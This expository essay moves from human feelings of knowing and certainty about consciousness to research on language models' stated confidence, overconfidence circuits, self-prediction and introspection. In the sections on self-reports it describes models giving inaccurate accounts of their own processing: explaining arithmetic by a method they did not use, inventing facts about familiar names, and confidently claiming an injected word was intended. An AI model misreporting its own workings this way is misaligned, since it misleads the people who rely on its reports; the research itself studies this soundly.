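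In *Seeds of self-knowledge*, Dokic (2012) connects the feelings more closely with knowing one's own mind. People who judge by their feelings seem to gain information that they could hardly get through perception, memory or inference. In *Episodic remembering and affective metacognition*, Dokic suggests that even the sense of reliving a past event is such a feeling, produced by processes that monitor where information came from. If so, when a woman seems to relive locking the door, her feeling reflects how those processes classified the source of the image, and they could be wrong. Dokic acknowledges that there is no direct psychological evidence for this feeling yet.

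Arango-Muñoz accepts that some feelings depend on concepts. In one experiment, people studied 60 pairs of words and predicted how many they would remember after ten minutes, a day or a week. They gave similar predictions for every delay, unless they had to consider several delays together or the question mentioned forgetting. Thinking about forgetting changed how sure they were, although it presumably didn't change what they had stored.

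This dispute matters less for a listener than for the person's own report. A feeling that merely prompts a search can be evidence that a name is in memory, just as dark clouds are evidence of rain although they are not about rain. In the person's own report, "I feel I could get it" mostly describes the feeling, but "I can tell it's stored" adds a theory about where the feeling comes from. That theory may be wrong even if she remembers the name a minute later.

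A feeling that guides action could also be useful without being well calibrated. If searching memory takes little effort and failing to recall a name has serious consequences, a person may benefit from feeling more optimistic about recalling it than the facts justify.

### Using confidence to check confidence

Suppose the woman defends her certainty about the door by saying that she has nearly always been right when she felt this sure. She is relying on her memory of those occasions, and she trusts that memory because she feels sure of it. Someone whose confidence was worthless could say the same thing with equal conviction. She would then be about as likely to feel certain of her record whether or not it was good, so that certainty would give her no reason to trust her confidence.

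David Hume raised a related worry, which Schwitzgebel (2022) describes in *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism*. Hume thought people should slightly doubt even the simplest sum, because they sometimes make mistakes, then doubt their estimate of that doubt, and so on until no confidence is left. Schwitzgebel replies that endless doubts can add up to a small total. A person who starts out certain might subtract 5 percentage points for a possible mistake, 2.5 for a mistake in that estimate, then 1.25, and so on, and never fall below 90%. She might also decide on reflection that she had been too cautious, and become more confident again.

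Michaelian similarly argues that a monitor that is right 80% of the time already improves a person's beliefs, so it doesn't need a second monitor to check it. These replies stop the regress, but they don't show that anyone's confidence is accurate. A monitor can work well even if the person has no way to know that it does.

Testing confidence requires a check that doesn't depend on it. Researchers can compare quiz answers with an encyclopedia, or a witness's choice with a film of a staged crime. Passing such a test is informative because confidence can fail it, as it does with deceptive questions. Researchers still rely on their own eyes and memories to read the results, but the same is true of all evidence, so this gives no special reason to distrust confidence.

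Many reports can't be checked, such as what someone was thinking on a bus last Tuesday. The usual reply is that if confidence predicts accuracy where researchers can test it, it should also do so where they can't, provided the same process is at work in similar conditions. This argument is most convincing when the untested case differs only in that nobody kept a record. For example, results from the gallery tour are a good indication of how well people remember an ordinary afternoon in a museum, if nobody has since misled them about it.

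The inference fails if something raises confidence in the untested case without improving accuracy. A good record for witnesses' first identifications does not justify believing what a witness says after an officer has praised her choice.

It can also fail when the process stays the same but the surroundings change. Reber and Unkelbach describe a study in which German students did better than American students at judging whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, and chose it. Recognition worked because newspapers write more about large cities. It would be a poor guide to how common different causes of death are, because news reports cover homicide far more than stomach cancer, though stomach cancer was about five times as common as homicide according to one 1978 study.

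People may not notice such a change. Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements that they knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 hours". When all the easily readable statements in training were false, participants later judged unfamiliar statements to be truer if they were harder to read. They also became less inclined to believe repeated statements, although the training had varied only the colour contrast. They had applied a rule about ease of reading to the ease that comes from repetition, without evidence that it held there.

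Lack of feedback is the most serious problem for reports about inner experience. Frise quotes Proust's view that the reliability of these feelings depends partly on "the existence and quality of the feedback provided". The cases researchers can test are often those in which people's mistakes also get corrected in everyday life. A person learns that she was wrong about a name when someone tells her the right one, but nothing similar happens when she misdescribes a mental image. Her good record with names may result from corrections that her reports about images have lacked. Calibrating introspection through practical abilities has a similar limit.

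### Certainty that one is conscious

Even people who doubt their reports about particular experiences usually feel certain that they have experiences. Philosophers call having experiences phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is something it is like to taste coffee or feel pain. Some think the certainty that we have it needs no outside check. They argue that appearance and reality coincide in the case of pain, unlike that of a straight stick that looks bent in water. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, quotes Philip Goff's remark that "all there is to a feeling is how it feels" and David Chalmers's claim that simply having an experience puts a person in an intimate epistemic relation to it.

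If nobody could be certain of being conscious without being conscious, such certainty would be conclusive evidence of consciousness, because its probability without consciousness would be zero. The claim that anyone in pain knows it doesn't make certainty about pain conclusive in the same way. That requires the converse, that anyone who is certain of being in pain is in pain. Goff makes this claim as well. In a passage that Cortesi quotes, Goff says that a person attending to her pain can't be wrong about feeling that way.

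Illusionists reject the second claim. They hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, and Frankish, in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, says that the task is then to explain why it seems to. Schwitzgebel notes that it is unclear how radical this view is, since illusionists may be denying only a dubious philosophical notion of experience. On any version of illusionism, brain processes lead people to judge that they have phenomenal experiences even though no such experiences exist. People's certainty is then something to explain, and citing it as proof of these experiences assumes that illusionism is false.

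Chalmers has answered that the existence of consciousness is more obvious than the premises of any argument against it. Philosophers call this a Moorean argument, after G. E. Moore, who defended the existence of the external world. In *How can you be so sure?* (2022), François Kammerer argues that the argument fails because its defenders can't adequately support its main premise without begging the question. As Schwitzgebel explains it, Kammerer asks whether it is obvious that the existence of consciousness is obvious, and the same question arises about each further answer.

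Schwitzgebel finds this too much like Hume's regress, because something can be obvious enough to outweigh an argument without being obvious at every higher level. Kammerer replied in the comments that the two cases differ because nobody has given a strong argument that 7 + 5 is not 12, whereas he thinks there are strong scientific and philosophical arguments for illusionism. The same arguments count against any special knowledge of consciousness, so the higher-level doubts all support the same side. The dispute therefore depends partly on how good those arguments are, which nobody can settle by how sure they feel.

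Illusionists still have to explain why the certainty is so strong. People stop believing most visual illusions once they learn about them. In *Can you believe it?* (2018), Kammerer argues that illusionism must also explain why people are so reluctant to accept that consciousness is an illusion. Schwarz suggests that how human cognition works might explain why people seem to have special access to their experiences. In *Certainty and Our Sense of Acquaintance with Experiences* (2021), Kammerer doubts that people are specially certain about their experiences. Kammerer also argues that certainty would not explain why experiences seem directly present to people, a point Schwarz accepts.

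Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, concedes that arguably no existing illusionist theory explains why illusionism seems absurd, and proposes a new one. Its success would matter because the strength of people's certainty that they are conscious would favour the existence of consciousness if the best illusionist theory predicted only a mild conviction, but would favour neither side if that theory predicted equally strong certainty.

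## How language models produce a stated confidence

Psychologists can only infer the process that makes a person feel certain. With a language model, researchers can record the numbers it computes as it answers, change some of them, and see whether its stated confidence changes.

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. The model uses the activations at the last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It adds one of these tokens to the text, often the most probable, and repeats the process.

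Suppose a model continuing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" gives "Canberra" a probability of 70% and "Sydney" 20%. These token probabilities are a kind of confidence, but they also depend on wording. If a model divides its probability between "New York" and "NYC", each gets a lower probability than the answer they both express.

A stated confidence, which researchers call verbal confidence, is text the model generates. When a user asks how sure it is, the model generates "85%" or "almost certain" the same way it generated its answer, "Canberra". The text it is continuing includes that answer but not the 70% probability the model assigned to it. If the stated figure reflects that probability at all, it must do so through the model's activations.

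### How accurate the two kinds of confidence are

Kadavath and colleagues did much of the early work in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. They also had models judge whether their own answers were true, and trained them to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer.

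Stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities without being more informative. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, gave 7,227 trivia questions to Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which answered 75.5% correctly. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for its token probabilities. But token probabilities were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.74.

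In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models from late 2025. For each trivia question, they asked the model for the answer in one conversation and whether it knew the answer in another.

| | GPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 85.2% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| "Yes" replies when asked if it knew | 92.6% | 96.3% | 82.2% |
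| Wrong answers after "yes" | 12.3% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Right answers after "no" | 54.0% | 77.0% | 81.8% |
| Type 2 d′ | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Type 2 d′ measures how well a model's "yes" and "no" replies separate the questions it gets right from the ones it gets wrong. A score of 0 is chance, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate. All of these models usually got the questions they said "yes" to right, but mainly because they knew most of the answers. A "no" was a poor sign of ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to almost 18% of the questions and got more than 80% of those right.

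Measuring only how often the replies matched the results would hide this. Gemini's replies matched its results 90.7% of the time, the highest rate of the three, but it would have reached 92.7% by always replying "yes".

### Computed on request or stored in advance

These scores do not show where a stated confidence comes from. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) compared two hypotheses. The first is that a model works out its confidence only when asked. The second is that it automatically evaluates an answer as it finishes the answer, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves it on request.

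Researchers showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break. The prompt then asked for a confidence rating in ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A model's activations at any token depend only on the text up to that point, so the activations at the line break could not reflect the coming request. If they contained an evaluation that affected the rating, the model must have made that evaluation without being asked.

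The researchers first took 25 questions that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding the resulting pattern to the model's activations at the line break, a technique called steering, raised its stated confidence on other questions, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. Steering at the line break worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62, while steering at the final position, where the model generates its rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect.

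Steering shows that a pattern can change confidence, but not that the model normally relies on it. To test whether it does, the researchers used patching. They replaced the answer with an uninformative average, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

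Activations at the line break seem to carry information about the model's confidence, beyond the answer itself. The researchers swapped these activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not have this effect. If the line break had stored only the answer, for the model to evaluate later, the swapped activations should have disrupted the rating in the same way however confident the model had been about the question they came from.

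The last test traced the route the information took. A position takes in information from earlier positions through attention, which researchers can switch off between chosen positions. With a short prompt, cutting off the final position from the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control. Cutting off the final position from the line break changed about 21%. Cutting off the line break from the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

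Each of these cuts left most ratings intact, so the model probably has other routes too. With a longer prompt, cutting the direct link between the line break and the final position made no difference, apparently because the information could pass through the words in between. Kumaran and colleagues regard stored evaluation as the main route in the settings they studied, but not the only one.

Results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In Magistral, however, replacing the activations at the line break with an average did not affect the rating. Information about confidence was spread through the written reasoning, and the model could presumably retrieve it from there.

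### What the stored evaluation contains

On a first-order account, the model's stated confidence would come from the token probabilities that produced its answer. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, including their average and minimum. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

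The researchers also intervened at the position just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, patching or averaging the activations there did not affect stated confidence. They conclude that stated confidence is consistent with a second-order account, in which a further process evaluates how well the finished answer fits the question.

This is good evidence that stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities, but weaker evidence that the extra information is about whether the answer is correct. Average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. Some of the 38% could therefore reflect how familiar the topic is or how plausible the answer sounds, cues that can mislead models as they do people.

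### Components that inflate confidence

Small models can be extremely overconfident. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one before asking it to rate its confidence. Its confidence often dropped sharply. They compared the activations before and after the replacement to identify the components that contributed most to the original high rating. Most were in the middle and late layers, and many recurred across all three sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' internal bias toward high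 ratings over low ones.

They then altered the ten most important components in two ways while the model rated all its answers, right and wrong. Steering subtracted a pattern associated with overconfidence, and averaging replaced each component's output with a fixed average. The table shows the expected calibration error for each method, using the best result from several strengths for steering.

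| Model and questions | Before | After steering | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.295 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.374 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.261 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.245 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.166 |

PopQA and NQOpen ask for short facts, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The improvements are large, especially on the short facts. Steering also worked in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. As a practical remedy, though, steering did worse than Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction that adjusts the stated numbers afterwards. Platt scaling gave lower error in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report.

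Well-calibrated ratings can also be uninformative, like Ann's in the quiz example. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each rating and the result, penalises such ratings. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger steering probably removed some useful differences between the ratings.

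A further experiment tested what the components respond to. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen2.5-3B answered "architect". The researchers replaced wrong answers like this one with the correct answer ("politician"), a synonym for it ("political leader"), a plausible mistake ("priest") or something irrelevant ("board game"). Each kind of replacement lowered the model's preference for high ratings by about the same amount on average. The components seem to raise the model's stated confidence in the answer it gave, whether or not that answer is true.

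### Whether the two findings conflict

Kumaran and colleagues describe an evaluation of the answer, while Zhao and colleagues describe components that are largely insensitive to whether the answer is correct. Both could be right, because the first study mainly explains why a model rates some answers higher than others, and the second why its ratings are too high overall. A model could store a useful evaluation after its answer and then inflate it when producing the rating. It would then be overconfident but still informative, like Ben in the quiz example.

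Zhao and colleagues traced their components using only the cases in which inserting the truth had lowered confidence. When they separately analysed the cases in which it had raised confidence, the ten most important components were all different. The models may therefore have a second mechanism that is more sensitive to the truth.

The "board game" result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model evaluates how well an answer fits its question, because a board game is not an occupation. However, when Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B answers it had not produced, it rejected irrelevant answers much more reliably than plausible ones. Model size may explain the difference. Nobody has yet run both sets of tests on the same model, which would be the most direct way to find out.

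### Judging whether an answer is available

A model can also judge whether it will answer a question successfully before it tries, which resembles the feeling of knowing. Some of the mechanisms behind this judgement respond to familiar names. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found patterns in the activations of Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as a film's or an athlete's. Steering a model with these patterns could make it decline questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

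*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined factual questions about people by default, but a familiar name suppressed this refusal. If the name was familiar but the model lacked the requested fact, it could invent an answer. The mechanism resembles cue familiarity in people, as with the students who felt close to knowing which state Yale is in.

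If a model's judgement of whether it can answer a question came directly from its stored facts, training it on new facts should change that judgement too. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. They asked each model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its judgement. They then trained the models on factual answers. The last column of the table shows the effect of training the judgement too, after training on the new facts.

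| Model | Accuracy before and after new facts | AUROC of judgement before and after new facts | AUROC after also training the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 | 0.830 |
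| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the judgements became less informative in six. Most of these declines were small, and the two smallest models' judgements were barely above chance to begin with. The decline was clearest in Qwen2.5-3B, which gained 12 percentage points in accuracy while its judgements fell almost to chance. Similarly, in Schwartz and Metcalfe's experiment with people, better recall did not come with a stronger feeling of knowing.

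After learning new facts, some models more often replied that they couldn't answer questions they would have got right, while the larger Qwen models more often replied that they could answer questions they then got wrong. Training a model once to judge whether it could answer did not fix the problem permanently. In a later experiment with three rounds of new facts, a judgement trained only in the first round fell from an AUROC of 0.798 to 0.754, while one that Fu and colleagues retrained each round stayed near 0.80.

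Fu and colleagues also looked for where in the model the judgement arises. They scrambled the name in a question, then restored the activations one layer at a time. The judgement recovered most when they restored layers about two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas earlier research had located factual associations about a third of the way through. This is consistent with the judgement forming after the model recalls facts, but they do not treat it as proof of a separate mechanism.

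On mathematics problems, the judgement became more extreme as the model wrote out more of its reasoning. This resembles Koriat's finding that people feel surer when more comes to mind. But the experiment measured how well the judgement at each stage predicted the model's final "yes" or "no", so it doesn't show whether the model became more accurate as it became more certain.

### Training models to judge their own knowledge

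Park and colleagues trained models to judge what they know without using examples of good judgements. They made many copies of a model, each with small random changes, and scored every copy on two separate conversations. Each copy answered a question in one conversation and, in the other, replied "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knew the answer. It earned one point for a correct answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matched whether it had answered correctly. The researchers then shifted the original model towards the copies that scored best, and repeated the process.

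If only the match had been rewarded, a model could have scored perfectly by answering every question wrongly and always replying "no". Awarding a point for correct answers removed that incentive.

In five small models, type 2 d′ rose from a range of 0.04–0.64 to a range of 0.89–1.02. Qwen2.5 3B scored highest, slightly above the three commercial models, although it answered only 51% of the questions correctly. But type 2 d′ does not correct for differences in accuracy as meta-d′ does, so comparisons between such different models are unreliable. Qwen2.5 1.5B provides cleaner evidence because its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one percentage point.

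A model trained to judge whether it knows a fact could have learned only which topics it tends to get right. To test this, Park and colleagues taught models made-up facts beforehand and left those facts out of the training. They report that the training still improved the models' judgements about whether they knew the made-up facts, which suggests that the models learned more than which ordinary topics are easy.

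### Confidence without self-report

A model trained on millions of human statements about confidence may imitate them. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by borrowing from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult test. In the Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it had been shown. The goal was to maximise the team's score, so the best strategy was for the model to keep the questions it was likely to get right.

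Ackerman compared these choices with the models' results on an earlier test of the same questions, adjusting for cues that any observer could use, such as a question's topic and length. Many of the 17 models were more likely to keep questions they had answered correctly on the earlier test, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. When Ackerman used the uncertainty in a model's token probabilities instead of its earlier results, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best case.

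The cues available to an observer often predicted the choices at least as well, and models sometimes misused them. Several models were more likely to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those. Some rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever scored higher with a teammate than the better player would have scored alone. Newer models tended to use their own confidence more. The newest in the study date from August 2025, so current models may do better.

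In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman showed a model a question from the earlier test and told it that its previous answer, which the prompt did not show, was wrong. To give a different answer, as instructed, the model had to work out what it would normally say. Some models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral request to answer again, but the increase was at most about half of what was possible. For three OpenAI models, Ackerman could not explain the effect by random guessing, deliberately implausible choices or added noise.

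### Declining to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave them the same questions again with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in the first round, based on token probabilities, was a far better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty or wording.

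The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence. It abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest towards high confidence. This large effect is less conclusive than it looks, because the steering pattern could include a tendency to abstain as well as a lack of confidence. The researchers had found the pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which its preference was weaker.

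Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, but it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. People likewise act on their confidence even when it is barely related to accuracy. A model's stated confidence can therefore be evidence of an internal state that affects its behaviour, even if it is weak evidence that its answer is true.

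Models do not use their confidence in every way that would help them. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chances of success before and after attempting problems. Both ratings predicted whether the models succeeded, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when they were less confident.

Cao and colleagues then used the ratings to decide when Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try a problem again. Its accuracy across 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts each. Combining the results of four attempts at every problem gave 53.7%. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model's monitoring was useful, but it needed an external procedure to help with control.

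### Finding and correcting mistakes

Error detection is a harder test of second-order evaluation, because a model's token probabilities normally favour the answer it gave. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. It said that 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones were correct, so it caught about a third of its mistakes.

Token probabilities did not predict which of its wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Its stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and activations at the line break after the answer were the best (0.96). When the researchers obscured the answer, Gemma lost almost all of its ability to detect errors, but restoring the line break's original activations recovered about 74% of that ability. Averaging out those activations alone did not impair error detection, apparently because the last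 token of the answer carried much of the same information.

These results count against a simple first-order account, but they are weaker evidence against a postdecisional one, because Gemma processed its finished answer again before evaluating it, even though it received no new facts about the question.

Gemma then had a chance to answer again, which raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Its stated confidence was almost useless for predicting which of these changes would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.52. Its activations predicted this somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.61, so they contained a little information about which mistakes Gemma could fix that was missing from its stated confidence.

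## Whether language models' reports about their own states are accurate

Researchers can check a model's trivia answers in an encyclopedia. To check its explanation of how it found an answer, or its claim that it is enjoying a conversation, they have to compare its words with its activations.

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises familiar names also traced how it adds 36 and 59. Some components estimated the rough size of the sum, while others calculated that it ends in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

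Models learn to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, and this training doesn't require a model's explanation to match its own method. An observer who had seen only the problem and the answer would probably have given the same explanation as the model, as with Nisbett and Wilson's participants.

### What makes a report introspective

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. In one of their two examples from Google's Gemini models, the model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't do this, and they conclude that it was imitating human writers.

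In the other example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini about its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among possible tokens. Gemini has no direct access to this setting, but the setting affects its text. At a low temperature, Gemini noted that its recent responses had been consistent and focused, and correctly inferred that the temperature was low. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

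Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too generous. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can tell whether she has a fever, but not by introspection. They propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation.

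In one test, four GPT and Gemini models were bad at judging their own temperature setting. They nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, their judgements were no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did. Gemini's correct answer therefore seems to have been partly luck.

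Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four criteria for an introspective report.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | Claude's claim that it carried the 1 |
| Grounding | The report would change if the state were different | "I am a transformer-based language model", if the model only learned to say this in training |
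| Internality | The model does not infer the state from its own earlier output | Gemini's estimate of its temperature |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before or while reporting it | "I am thinking about love", if a researcher has only made the word "love" more likely |

Lindsey acknowledges that the last criterion is hard to demonstrate directly. One indirect test is to ask the model whether it notices any unexpected thoughts. An impulse to say "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes", so answering "yes" requires a further step that registers the impulse.

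### Predicting one's own answers

If a model has privileged access to its own tendencies, it should predict its behaviour better than another model can. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) with questions about hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were given a particular sentence to complete. They then gave it the sentence in a separate conversation and compared its response with the prediction.

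Untrained models did poorly, so the researchers trained each model on examples of its own behaviour. They also trained other models on the same examples and tested all of them on new kinds of prompt.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

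Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one model being more capable. More training examples did not eliminate the difference.

The models' predictions also reflected how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated model would predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. Training models on their own behaviour cut their average error in predicting these frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3. The training examples included only the most likely answer, so they contained no direct information about how often the model would give others.

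In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on responses from Claude, but gave it no new questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate their answer internally and then work out a property of it, such as its second letter. This would explain why they failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would change an answer when a user questioned it. GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy, slightly better than Llama's own 74.5%.

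Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models without any special training. For pairs of sentences, they compared the probability a model assigned to each sentence with its answer when asked which was better English. They ran a similar test on which word should come next in a text.

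If a model could access its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model. One study tested this by including models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's answers tended to match the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model.

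This suggests another explanation for Binder's main result. GPT-4o and Llama are very different models, so each may predict itself well because no other model in the test resembles it as closely. A woman might similarly predict her identical twin's answers by imagining her own, without access to her twin's mind. But Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves, so their result doesn't rule out that such training can produce the ability to introspect.

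### Implanting a concept

Lindsey tested whether models can report a state that researchers have put in them, using a form of steering called concept injection. Lindsey found the pattern for "bread", for example, by recording a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations after similar requests about other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and added the pattern on some trials. On every trial, Lindsey asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

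A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent answer, said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a steered model tends to write about the injected concept and could otherwise infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in the 100 trials without an injection. Injections also did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

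In this experiment, a report of an injected thought is therefore strong evidence that there was one. Claude gave no false alarms in a hundred trials, which means its actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, but even at that rate correct detections would be about seven times as common as false alarms. A denial is much weaker evidence that nothing was injected, because Claude failed to detect most of the injected thoughts. When "ocean" was injected, for example, it said that it detected nothing and added that the ocean was calm.

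Even the successful reports included details Lindsey could not check. When Claude detected "algorithms", it compared the experience to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. The experiment supports Claude's claims that a thought was injected and that it was about algorithms, but it does not show that anything in Claude corresponded to the light.

### Claiming an unintended word

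In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then replaced its response with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the experiment but injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations as it read the sentence, before the replaced word. Claude now more often said that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason. Injecting the concept of a different word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" later, when Lindsey asked the question. Claude seems to have judged whether it had meant to say the word partly by using its earlier activations.

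The result resembles choice blindness, except that Claude was misled by an internal state rather than a photograph. Its report depended on that state, as introspection requires, but was still false. In one case, Claude began to explain why "bread" had come to mind, then withdrew its claim, apparently because the explanation was too strange. In another, it made up a more plausible explanation and asserted it confidently, so its confidence seems to have depended on how plausible the explanation was.

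### Noticing a disturbance without identifying it

A model could detect that something is wrong with its activations without knowing what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's first experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. Detection rates depended heavily on the layer. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported a thought when there was no injection, though there were only 30 such trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama.

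Qwen detected an injection but gave a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words with no apparent relation to the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong answers should have been closer to it.

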